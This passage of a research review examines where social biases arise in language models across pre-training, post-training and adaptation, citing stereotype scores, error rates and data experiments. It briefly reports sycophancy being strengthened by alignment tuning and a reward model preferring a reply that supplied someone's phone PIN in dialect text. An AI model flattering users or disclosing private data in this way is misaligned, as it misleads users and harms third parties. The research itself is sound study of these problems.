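A model that has learned a fact can also get a question about it wrong if the question is worded in a form of language that is rare in its training data. In the dialect experiments, for example, GPT-4o-mini missed some questions it had answered correctly when only their dialect was changed.

The comparison of biographies across languages suggests that this effect can be large. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, so differences in fame cannot explain why the biographies in Bengali or Swahili were less accurate. These biographies improved when the request was written in English, so the models had evidently learned some facts that they failed to use when asked in the other language.

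Part of the problem comes from the tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build it to represent their training text as compactly as possible, so common English words become single tokens, while words in languages with little text on the web break into many short pieces. Badhe and colleagues explain that these pieces carry less meaning and give the model a weaker signal to learn from. Their examples include Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, and Sepedi, spoken in South Africa, whose complex word forms make the shortage of text worse.

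Performance also depends on the script. Many people in India type their languages in the Latin alphabet. The survey describes research in which models performed worse on these messages than on the same language in its own script, even when the models appeared to interpret the request correctly.

Errors can also arise at the last step, when software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Common settings limit the choice to the most probable tokens, so they can exclude a rare surname even though the model gave it some probability.

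The language of a prompt can also change which associations a model shows. In *Cross-Care*, Llama and Mistral models tended to link diseases with women when the sentences were in Chinese and with men when they were in French. The researchers had no good explanation, but suspected that the mix of languages in pre-training matters more than later training. Testing only in English could therefore miss disparities that affect people who use the model in other languages.

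## At which stage of training do the biases appear?

Language models pick up stereotyped associations very early in pre-training, while they are still learning to produce fluent text. Ordinary post-training leaves most of these associations in place, but it can greatly change what a model writes. For example, it can make the model portray workers in stories as women more often. Nearly all of this evidence comes from stereotype scores and similar measures. Few researchers have tracked error rates for different groups from one training stage to the next, so it is less certain when gaps in those rates appear.

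### Associations form early

The most detailed evidence comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, in which Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved partway through training. The main models were OLMo 2, in versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Pythia, with 1 billion. The OLMo 2 checkpoints also cover the two stages after pre-training: a shorter stage called mid-training, and then post-training.

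The researchers used two collections of sentence pairs. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs, such as a sentence saying that old people can't learn new tricks and the same sentence about young people. The part of StereoSet that they used has 2,106 pairs, which differ in the trait instead of the group. The researchers computed how probable the model found each sentence, adjusted for length, and counted how often it favoured the stereotyped one:

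stereotype score = pairs in which the stereotyped sentence has the higher log-probability per byte / all pairs.

A score of 50% means no overall preference. Like other stereotype scores, it is not an error rate.

The scores of the smallest OLMo 2 model rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pre-training, and then stayed roughly level until the end of post-training. In a separate run of the same model, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before any training to 54.8% after 6,000 steps and 57.7% after 20,000.

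The untrained model scored below 50%, and only 20.7% on the pairs about religion, although it had learned nothing about any group. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so it probably favours whichever sentence divides into fewer tokens for its length. The wording of the pairs can therefore move a score well away from 50%, so the change in score during training is a better guide to what a model has learned than the distance from 50%.

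Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test with right and wrong answers, which could have linked stereotypes to errors. Some of its questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown", but a biased model may pick the stereotyped person. However, early checkpoints often gave no valid answer. The two smaller OLMo 2 models also picked some answer letters much more often than others, even after post-training. This can hide a bias because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters.

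### What the corpus has to do with it

The smallest OLMo 2 model's stereotype scores rose during pre-training as it got better at predicting the last word of a passage. Across 40 checkpoints, the correlation between this ability and the stereotype score was 0.90 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 for StereoSet. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will be correlated.

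To look for a more specific link, the researchers compared the models' preferences with samples of their training text. They measured how strongly the text connects a group word with a trait word using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log₂ [ (n(group, trait) + 1) × M / ((n(group) + 1) × (n(trait) + 1)) ].

Here M is the number of words in the sample, n(group) and n(trait) are how often each word occurs, and n(group, trait) is how often the group word occurs within 40 words of the trait word. The researchers then subtracted the PMI of the opposite trait from the PMI of the stereotyped one.

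For example, one StereoSet pair describes Italy as full of lazy people or of diligent people. Consider a hypothetical sample of a billion words that contains 100,000 mentions of Italy, 50,000 of "lazy" and 10,000 of "diligent". If "lazy" occurs near 20 of the mentions of Italy and "diligent" near 2, the PMI is about 2.1 for "lazy" and 1.6 for "diligent", a difference of 0.5. "Lazy" occurs near Italy ten times as often as "diligent", partly because it is five times as common overall.

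The researchers ranked the sentence pairs once by this difference and once by the model's preference, then correlated the two rankings after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation before training. From step 2,000 on, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both the smallest OLMo 2 model and Pythia, on both collections of pairs. In OLMo 2, it remained fairly stable through post-training.

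This result is more consistent with models learning associations from word patterns than the results of *Cross-Care* were. *Cross-Care* found that counts of nearby words poorly predicted models' associations between diseases and groups. The difference may be partly because PMI corrects for how common each word is. The evidence is still a correlation, and researchers could test for a causal link by changing the training text and checking whether the associations change too.

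### Different seeds and different data

Yahia and colleagues could partly do this with models that other teams had trained. They began with ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training text. The final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% overall, but from 45.8% to 65.3% for pairs about physical appearance.

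The researchers take this to mean that overall scores can hide larger differences in particular biases. But only 72 pairs are about physical appearance, so 19.44 points is 14 pairs. If each model chose between the sentences by tossing a coin weighted to match the average score, the standard deviation between seeds would be about 5.8 points on those 72 pairs and 1.2 on all 1,677. The actual figures are 5.9 and 1.2, so the small number of pairs is enough to explain why the scores for physical appearance varied more.

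The team then compared 25 models with a billion parameters each, trained in the same way on different mixtures of text. The models had similar profiles. All 25 scored between 68% and 83% on disability, for example, and between 37% and 49% on sexual orientation. Removing Reddit posts moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

Mixing two corpora, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, had no consistent effect. As the share of DCLM-Baseline rose from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points, the StereoSet scores were 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so most of these differences could be noise. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

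Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effects of data depend on the corpus and the type of bias. One kind of filter had a more consistent effect than this suggests. FineWeb-Edu is a classifier that selects educational web pages, and all four models trained on DCLM-Baseline text that it had selected scored lower on both tests than the model trained on the unfiltered corpus:

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
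|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, no further filter | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Top 10% by DCLM's own quality classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| Top 10% by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| Top 7%, two versions of the FineWeb-Edu filter | 58.6% and 54.9% | 61.7% and 59.7% |
| Top 3% by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |

The strictest filter lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.2 points, more than the full range across the ten seeds. The effect on StereoSet was at most about two points. All four filters use the same classifier on the same corpus, and each model comes from a single training run, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. It also doesn't show whether the filtered models make fewer mistakes about any group. A filter that favours educational pages could even remove rare facts about some groups.

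### Looking inside the model

A stereotype score could stay the same while the computation behind it changed. To check, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which copies numbers from one run of a model into another. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers ran the model on each sentence three times:

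1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input for the group word, such as "Italy", so that the model can barely recognise it.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activations for one token at one layer.

In each run, they measured the model's preference as the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the other sentence. They then calculated how much of the lost preference came back:

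recovery = (patched preference − corrupted preference) / (clean preference − corrupted preference).

A recovery of 1 means the patched activations fully restored the preference, and 0 means they had no effect. The researchers repeated this for different tokens and layers to map where information about the group influences the preference.

In the smallest OLMo 2 model before post-training, for example, the clean preference on the gender pairs was 0.241, and noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the group word's activations at the first layer raised it to about 0.212, which recovered 0.70 of the drop.

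Noise on the group word removed only 40% of the preference in this case, compared with just over half for race and profession. Some of the remaining preference may come from information that survived the noise. But a model may also assign a higher probability to "lazy" than to "diligent" whatever country the sentence is about, and that part of the preference would not reflect stereotypes about Italy.

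The team compared models from three families, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, before and after post-training. Recovery followed a similar pattern across the layers in both versions, differing by at most 0.17 at any point. They also copied activations between the two versions of a model. When they patched the group word at the first layer, using activations from the other version instead of the same one barely changed recovery, by at most 0.024.

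These results suggest that post-training preserved most of the mechanisms behind the preferences. But the first-layer result is not very surprising, because restoring those activations largely restores the information about which word was there. Post-training also changed the parameters very little. The median similarity between corresponding sets of parameters before and after was at least 0.987 in all three families, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

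The strength of the preferences changed somewhat more:

| Change in preference after post-training | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Only the two increases for profession and the 8.1% increase for gender are statistically distinguishable from zero. Post-training therefore strengthened some stereotyped preferences and did not clearly weaken any.

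### Does the remedy have to come in pre-training?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They studied ordinary post-training, which aims to produce a helpful assistant. Its failure to remove stereotypes is weak evidence that post-training designed to remove them would also fail, just as testing ordinary ways of fine-tuning BART could not show that a targeted method would fail.

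Models trained on 25 ordinary data recipes had similar bias profiles, which also weakens the case for fixing bias in pre-training rather than post-training. If the small changes under ordinary post-training count against fixing bias there, this similarity should count against fixing it by changing the data. A developer can't expect much from removing one source or adjusting a mixture. Changes to pre-training that target bias directly might do better, but this study did not test any.

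The early appearance of a bias doesn't determine the best time to reduce it either. Models also learn grammar early in pre-training, and developers can still change a model's style afterwards. The models studied were small by current standards, and the patching experiments used only versions with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The scores also measure the probability a model assigns to sentences written by someone else. An assistant could still assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence but rarely write one.

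### What models write after post-training

Studies of the text that models produce have found larger changes. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) followed associations between gender and 220 occupations from a training corpus to finished assistants in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. They searched Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo model, for sentences that mention an occupation together with words such as "he" or "she". They then had three versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo write more than 3 million short texts about people in these occupations.

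In the corpus, female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 of the 220 occupations. The researchers measured the imbalance as the distance between each occupation's share of female words and an even split. The average was 0.25 in the corpus, equivalent to a 75% to 25% split. It rose to 0.35 in texts from the pre-trained model, which mentioned women even less than its training data did. It fell to 0.21 after instruction tuning and rose back to 0.25 after further preference optimisation.

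The average fell, although some fields became less balanced. Construction improved from 0.43 in the pre-trained model to 0.23 in the final one, but healthcare support worsened from 0.02 to 0.37 and cleaning from 0.04 to 0.33. The pre-trained model had mentioned women too rarely in almost every field, which made these typically female fields look balanced. Post-training raised women's share in most occupations, so these fields now tilted towards women, and the difference between "men's jobs" and "women's jobs" remained.

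The instruction data may explain part of the shift, because at 61% male to 39% female they were less skewed towards male than the corpus. In the preference optimisation data, the preferred answers were more balanced than the rejected ones.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar shift in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. The researchers tested it after pre-training and after each of three stages of post-training: instruction tuning, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. At each stage, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations from prompts that did not specify their gender. Another language model classified the main character in each of the 9,600 stories as a man, a woman or neither.

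The researchers compared the stages using odds, the share of stories about women divided by the share about men. The odds were 2.31 times the pre-trained model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the pre-trained model wrote about women in half of its stories for some occupation, the share would rise to 70%, 73% and 76% at these stages. If it did so in 5% of its stories, the share would reach only about 14% after reinforcement learning.

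Women can therefore become more common in every occupation while the stereotypes persist. Over all four stages together, the odds that the model wrote about a woman were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. The model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would predict in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

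The 95% confidence intervals for the three stages overlap widely (1.7 to 3.1 for the first, 2.1 to 4.6 for the last), so the evidence that post-training as a whole raised the odds is much stronger than the evidence that each further stage did. Some of the first increase may also come from the wording of the prompts, because the pre-trained model continued the opening of a story, while the later versions followed an instruction to write one. Thaler and colleagues had to change their prompts in the same way.

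The instruction data for OLMo 3 do not explain the increase. Female words were only 7.7% more common in them than male words, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Gadhia and colleagues consider both findings inconsistent with such a large shift towards women.

Neither study measured errors. A second experiment by Gadhia and colleagues, in which the prompt did state the gender, comes closer to measuring a difference in how well the model treats men and women. The pre-trained model wrote more varied stories about women than about men. Post-training made stories about men 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied in content. Stories about women became only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after instruction tuning, and this gain was no longer statistically significant after the later stages.

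### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Researchers can test how much the result of post-training depends on the pre-trained model by giving different models the same post-training. Comparing a single model before and after post-training can't show this. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction collections, Flan and Tulu 2, using three random seeds.

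They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. One is preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. The list includes stereotyping, but most of the biases have nothing to do with social groups.

The researchers listed each model's 32 scores and measured the distance between the lists. Models that shared a pre-trained model were on average 11% closer than those that didn't. Models that shared instruction data were only 4% closer. Pre-training therefore mattered more, but both effects were modest. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the models fall into groups, grouping them by pre-trained model scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03.

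OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the effect of "pre-training" here includes more than the training text. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which may preserve more of the pre-trained model than full fine-tuning. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

Some of the biases barely showed until after fine-tuning. One test measured whether a model judges the logic of an argument by how believable its conclusion is. On a scale from −1 to 1, the pre-trained OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the models were still biased in the same direction as their original family. Pre-training seems to have determined the direction of the bias, even though a test of the pre-trained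 model alone would have missed it.

Post-training can also greatly strengthen a tendency that was barely present before. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's opinion, and other cases where a hint in the prompt sways the answer. Pre-trained models almost never followed such hints, but they already had a weak internal signal for doing so, and post-training made it three to five times as strong. So not all biases stay as stable through post-training as stereotype scores do, although the biases in this study don't concern social groups.

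### Gaps that post-training may add

Post-training could also create gaps between groups of users. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) report in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that aligning models with people's preferences created disparities in how models handle English dialects and opinions from and about different countries. Alignment also improved performance in several languages. A gap between dialects can open even when answers improve in all of them, if they improve more in one than in the others.

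One possible source of bias is the reward model, a separate model that learns from people's choices between responses to score new ones. Developers often train an assistant to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model scores responses in one dialect less reliably, those scores will be less useful for training the assistant to serve speakers of that dialect.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They used software to rewrite the prompts and responses in African American English and checked how often each model still gave the better response the higher score. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave a refusal the higher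 score in the standard English version, but in the African American English version it favored a reply that supplied a PIN.

All 17 models gave lower scores to the rewritten responses than to the originals. With tweets and other texts written by people, six models significantly favoured standard English and nine favoured African American English. Some of the penalty may therefore come from unnatural sentences produced by the software. The accuracy test also rewrote both the prompt and the responses, whereas assistants usually reply in standard English to a prompt in dialect. All the reward models favoured standard English replies to dialect prompts, so training an assistant with these models would discourage it from answering in the user's dialect.

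Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found no consistent penalty in ten other reward models. They tended to score standard English higher in problems about algorithms and African American English higher in problems about logic and planning, but all the differences were small. Neither Yang nor Mire and colleagues trained an assistant with these reward models, so it is unknown how far the reward models' errors would carry over into an assistant's answers.

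Pre-training also leaves models worse at processing African American English. Yang gave nine pre-trained models the same reasoning problems in that dialect and in standard English. All nine predicted the dialect less well, and on average they gave the actual next token a little over half the probability they gave it in standard English. Instruction-tuned models also answer less accurately in the dialect, and the tokenizer alone does not explain why. When Yang made nine of them read the problems one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

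With their usual tokenizers, these models lost 3.09 points of accuracy when the problems were in African American English. This is one of the few error rates reported in research on training stages, but Yang did not measure how the gap changed between stages. Some of the gap probably existed before post-training, because the pre-trained models predicted African American English poorly.

Post-training is a more likely source of gaps in refusals, because developers teach models when to decline requests mostly at that stage. Claude 3 Opus, for example, refused less-educated foreign users more often, and Gemma 3 did the same to users who said they were Black. Pre-training may still have supplied the associations that made the models treat these users differently. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions and user descriptions to an open model's checkpoints before and after each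 stage of post-training, and counting wrong answers and refusals separately.

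## Does bias in a pre-trained model carry over to the tasks it is adapted to?

When people adapt a model only by prompting it, its stereotypes carry over, and the occupations it linked most strongly to men or women remain the most skewed. When developers fine-tune a model as a classifier, the fine-tuning data usually matter more than the model's existing stereotypes, and weakening those stereotypes beforehand often changes the results only slightly. Most of the evidence is correlational, and a correlation can stay close to 1 even when the gap in errors shrinks by three quarters.

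### What the hypothesis predicts

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that bias in a pre-trained model carries over to downstream tasks. The strong form is that stereotypes learned in pre-training survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the downstream task. If so, weakening the stereotypes before fine-tuning should reduce disparities afterwards. The weak form is that the pre-trained model mostly determines the harm, whether through stereotypes or in some other way. If so, changing the pre-trained model should affect disparities more than changing the fine-tuning data does.

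A correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias is consistent with both forms but does not prove either, because the pre-training text and the task data can contain the same stereotype. For example, web pages mostly refer to nurses as "she", and so do the biographies a developer might collect to train a job classifier.

### Classifiers built on older models

Early tests mostly used models such as RoBERTa, which learn in pre-training by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next word. Developers typically adapted these models by adding a small classifier and fine-tuning the whole system on labelled examples.

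Steed and colleagues tested RoBERTa on two tasks. In the first, the model predicted each person's occupation, from a list of 28, using an online biography with the pronouns removed. They compared how often it was right for people whose biographies had used "she" and for people whose biographies had used "he". In the second, the model labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages as toxic or harmless. The researchers measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay".

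Before fine-tuning RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from their biographies, researchers applied a debiasing algorithm at various strengths, added random noise, or replaced the pre-trained parameters with random ones. The gender disparities across occupations barely changed. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Without pre-training, the disparities had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones, although accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%.

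In the unaltered model, intrinsic and extrinsic bias did correlate, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. To find out why, the researchers fitted a regression, which for occupations was

log(accuracy for "she" / accuracy for "he") = β₀ + β₁ × intrinsic bias + β₂ × share of "she" biographies + controls.

Accuracy here is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data was associated with a 6.5% rise in the accuracy ratio. A fall in intrinsic bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The contrast was smaller for toxic comments. A 10% rise in how often an identity term appeared in toxic comments was associated with a 6.3% rise in false flags, and a large rise in intrinsic bias was associated with a 3.7%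 rise.

Pre-training still had an effect, which appeared when the researchers removed every mention of the identity terms from the fine-tuning comments. They compared the resulting disparities with those of the original classifier and found these correlations:

| | Fine-tuning comments unchanged | All identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pre-trained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

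Bias in either the pre-trained model or the fine-tuning data was enough to reproduce much of the original pattern, which disappeared only when both biases were removed. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had already learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity from abusive uses of the word on the web. Debiasing a pre-trained model may therefore achieve little when the fine-tuning data contain the same bias, even if the model's stereotypes would cause harm on their own. However, the classifier without pre-training was only 67.4% accurate, even on the unchanged comments.

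Two other comparisons counted against the hypothesis. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied static word vectors, an older technology that represents each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. They made the vectors more or less biased, then used them in systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained systems in English and Spanish, no correlation between bias in the vectors and bias in the systems held reliably. The clearest positive correlation appeared in the pronoun task with one type of vector, where the task and the measure of bias in the vectors both used common career words.

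*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* compared 19 models, including GPT-2 and other models that predict the next word. It measured how much each model's scores varied between groups before adaptation, and again in classification or text generation. Few of the correlations between the two measurements were positive and statistically significant, and for religion some were significantly negative.

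### Debiasing that survived fine-tuning

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result from the same RoBERTa model. They first fine-tuned it on one dataset with a method that reduces bias, such as penalising the model for relying on words like "Muslim" when it detects hate speech. They then discarded the classifier layer and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without the bias-reducing method.

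Extra fine-tuning could change the results even without debiasing, so the researchers also tested that. The false positive rates were:

| Harmless text and classifier | Ordinary fine-tuning | Extra fine-tuning | Extra fine-tuning with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences mentioning a group, hate speech classifier trained on Stormfront posts | 26.9% | 23.0% | 18.8% |
| The same sentences, hate speech classifier trained on Gab posts | 27.9% | 33.3% | 24.7% |
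| Tweets in African American English, toxicity classifier | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.8% |

Debiasing gave the lowest rate each time, and the classifiers performed about as well as before, or better, on their main task. The improvement on tweets is the most reliable, because the results for news sentences varied by up to 10 points between training runs. In pronoun resolution, ordinary fine-tuning left a gap of 8.0 points between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. The extra fine-tuning widened the gap to 10.5 points, and debiasing reduced it only to 9.3.

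The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Jin's result in support of reducing bias upstream. However, Jin and colleagues debiased the model after pre-training, while training it on a similar task, such as detecting hate speech on a different website. Steed and colleagues altered general associations instead. They consider the two results compatible, since both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier.

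In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested general associations in newer models that predict the next word (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini). They trained each model to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, which reduced the gap between the two probabilities by 85% to 93%. They then fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income or credit risk from a description of a person.

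Disparities between men and women improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, but mostly by small amounts. On the employment and income data, the accuracy gap started at 9 to 15 percentage points and changed by no more than 0.3 points in any model. A measure that compares men's and women's true positive and false positive rates improved by 4% to 11%. Changes were larger for credit risk, the smallest dataset, but some were for the worse. For Llama, the same measure worsened from 0.130 to 0.240.

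These experiments partly support the strong form of the hypothesis, because reducing bias before fine-tuning reduced some disparities afterwards. They also suggest that most of the disparity in such prediction tasks has other causes. If stereotypes about loans and money had caused most of the income model's accuracy gap, removing about nine tenths of the measured stereotype should have reduced the gap by far more than 0.3 points.

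### Models adapted by prompting

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) argued in *Bias after Prompting* that the negative results might not apply to the way people now use models. They tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so they could compare the same model with and without a prompt.

The tests used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. Half the sentences are unambiguous. In "The nurse called the carpenter and told him about the leak", for example, "him" is the carpenter. In the other half, the pronoun could refer to either person. The intrinsic test compared the probabilities the model assigned to each occupation as a continuation. The prompted test used a multiple-choice question with "unknown" as an additional option.

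Earlier studies had usually measured intrinsic and extrinsic bias in different ways. Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure for both:

selection bias of an occupation = how often the model chooses it when the pronoun is male − how often it chooses it when the pronoun is female.

A model's overall bias is the average absolute value of this difference across 40 occupations. The team measured transfer by correlating the occupations' selection biases in the two tests. The correlation was at least 0.94 for all four models, with or without worked examples in the prompt. It was also at least 0.96 in versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning, so post-training alone cannot explain the correlation.

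Sivakumar and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on questions about other characteristics. With no examples in the prompt, the correlation was 0.42 for nationality, 0.47 for sexual orientation, 0.69 for religion, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status. These figures are much weaker evidence than the ones for gender because each is based on only a few groups. Age had two groups, old and not old, each tested with five random seeds. With two groups, even a small difference gives a correlation near 1 or −1 if it repeats across seeds.

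### The same pattern with fewer errors

A high correlation does not mean that prompting left the bias as large as before. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| | Intrinsic test | Prompt without examples | Prompt with three examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, stereotypical sentences | 5.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Errors, counter-stereotypical sentences | 33.2% | 8.5% | 5.9% | 17.4% |
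| Absolute gap | 27.7 points | 6.9 points | 5.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Ratio | 6.0 | 5.3 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Average selection bias, ambiguous sentences | 46.0% | 48.7% | 45.9% | 53.3% |
| Correlation with intrinsic bias | – | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The error rates cover only the unambiguous sentences, since ambiguous ones have no correct answer. A prompt without examples reduced the absolute gap by three quarters. The gap between sentences with female and male pronouns also shrank from 15.1 points to 2.6. Some of this improvement may come from the question format, which makes the task clearer than an unfinished sentence does.

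Adding three examples reduced errors further, but the ratio rose to 15 because errors on stereotypical sentences almost vanished. That ratio rests on about three errors per run, so it is unstable. Step-by-step reasoning made the gap more than twice as large as a plain question did. (The paper's text describes step-by-step reasoning as the fairest kind of prompt overall, but its own table shows the opposite.)

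Correlation ignores scale, so it would be exactly 1 even if every occupation's selection bias fell to a quarter. The ambiguous sentences also dominate the result because their biases are much larger, and prompting barely reduced them. The correlation therefore mostly reflects which person the model picks when the text doesn't settle the question, so it is closer to a stereotype score than to an error rate.

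In another experiment, the team put 100 counter-stereotypical examples in Llama's prompt, with the most biased occupations appearing most often. On unambiguous sentences, the bias reversed direction for many occupations, yet the overall correlation with intrinsic bias stayed above 0.9. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) gave Llama opposite instructions. The correlation was 0.96 when they asked it to promote gender equality and 0.97 when they asked it to embrace misogyny. Llama's error rate on counter-stereotypical sentences was 10.2% with the first instruction and 16.2% with the second.

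### Prompts meant to remove the bias

Sivakumar and colleagues tried several debiasing prompts. In some they asked the model to be fair, and in others they asked it to reconsider its first answer. In a "causality-based" method, they first asked the question with words replaced by neutral placeholders, then asked it again with the original words. Their own method was to put a counter-stereotype before the question, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women.

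| Model and prompt | Errors, stereotypical sentences | Errors, counter-stereotypical sentences | Average selection bias, all sentences | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no debiasing | 1.6% | 8.5% | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Request for fairness | 1.5% | 10.2% | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Reconsidering the answer | 1.7% | 11.2% | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Causality-based | 8.6% | 10.7% | 5.7% | 0.69 |
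| Counter-stereotype ("most") | 4.6% | 3.4% | 9.3% | −0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B, no debiasing | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.9% | 0.94 |
| Causality-based | 1.3% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 0.88 |
| Counter-stereotype ("most") | 9.7% | 0.7% | 18.1% | −0.74 |

Prompting the smaller Llama to be fair or to take a second look helped little, and errors on counter-stereotypical sentences rose. The causality-based prompt nearly closed the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, but only by increasing errors on both, and the total almost doubled. On the larger Llama, the same method reduced both the gap and the total number of errors. Falcon did much worse with it, making errors on 20% of stereotypical sentences and 26% of counter-stereotypical ones.

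The counter-stereotype worked well on the smaller model, reducing total errors and leaving only a small gap in the opposite direction. The larger model overcorrected, and its selection bias nearly doubled. Neutral control statements such as "all people are alive" had almost no effect, which showed that the content of the statement mattered. The method also requires someone to know in advance which stereotype a question might trigger.

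The researchers judge these methods largely by whether they lower the correlation, and conclude that none works consistently across models. That is also true when the methods are judged by errors, but the two standards rank them differently. On the larger Llama, the causality-based prompt made the model fairer and more accurate, but it would count as a failure by correlation, which was 0.88. The counter-stereotype broke the correlation on that model by creating a larger bias in the other direction.

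Sivakumar and colleagues recommend building fairer pre-trained models, but they do not claim that intrinsic bias causes the bias after prompting. In one experiment, they neutralised the ten most biased attention heads in Mistral (components that control how much the model draws on each earlier word). Errors on counter-stereotypical sentences in the intrinsic test fell from 26.4% to 15.9%. They did not then run the altered model on the multiple-choice prompts to test whether the improvement carried over.

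### Why the studies disagree

The method of adaptation probably explains part of the disagreement. A short prompt contains little that could override what the model has learned, while fine-tuning data can teach a classifier new associations. Arzaghi and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. Besides fine-tuning their debiased models, they kept the parameters fixed and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations. On the employment data, debiasing reduced the accuracy gap by 2.6 to 9.5 points with the parameters fixed, compared with at most 0.3 points after fine-tuning. The contrast was much weaker on the income data and for other measures. Jin and colleagues also froze their debiased models, and in two of three cases the bias was worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

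Bias can also persist after fine-tuning. The summarisers that gave people the wrong nationality had been fine-tuned, but their errors still correlated at about 0.8 with the associations they had before fine-tuning.

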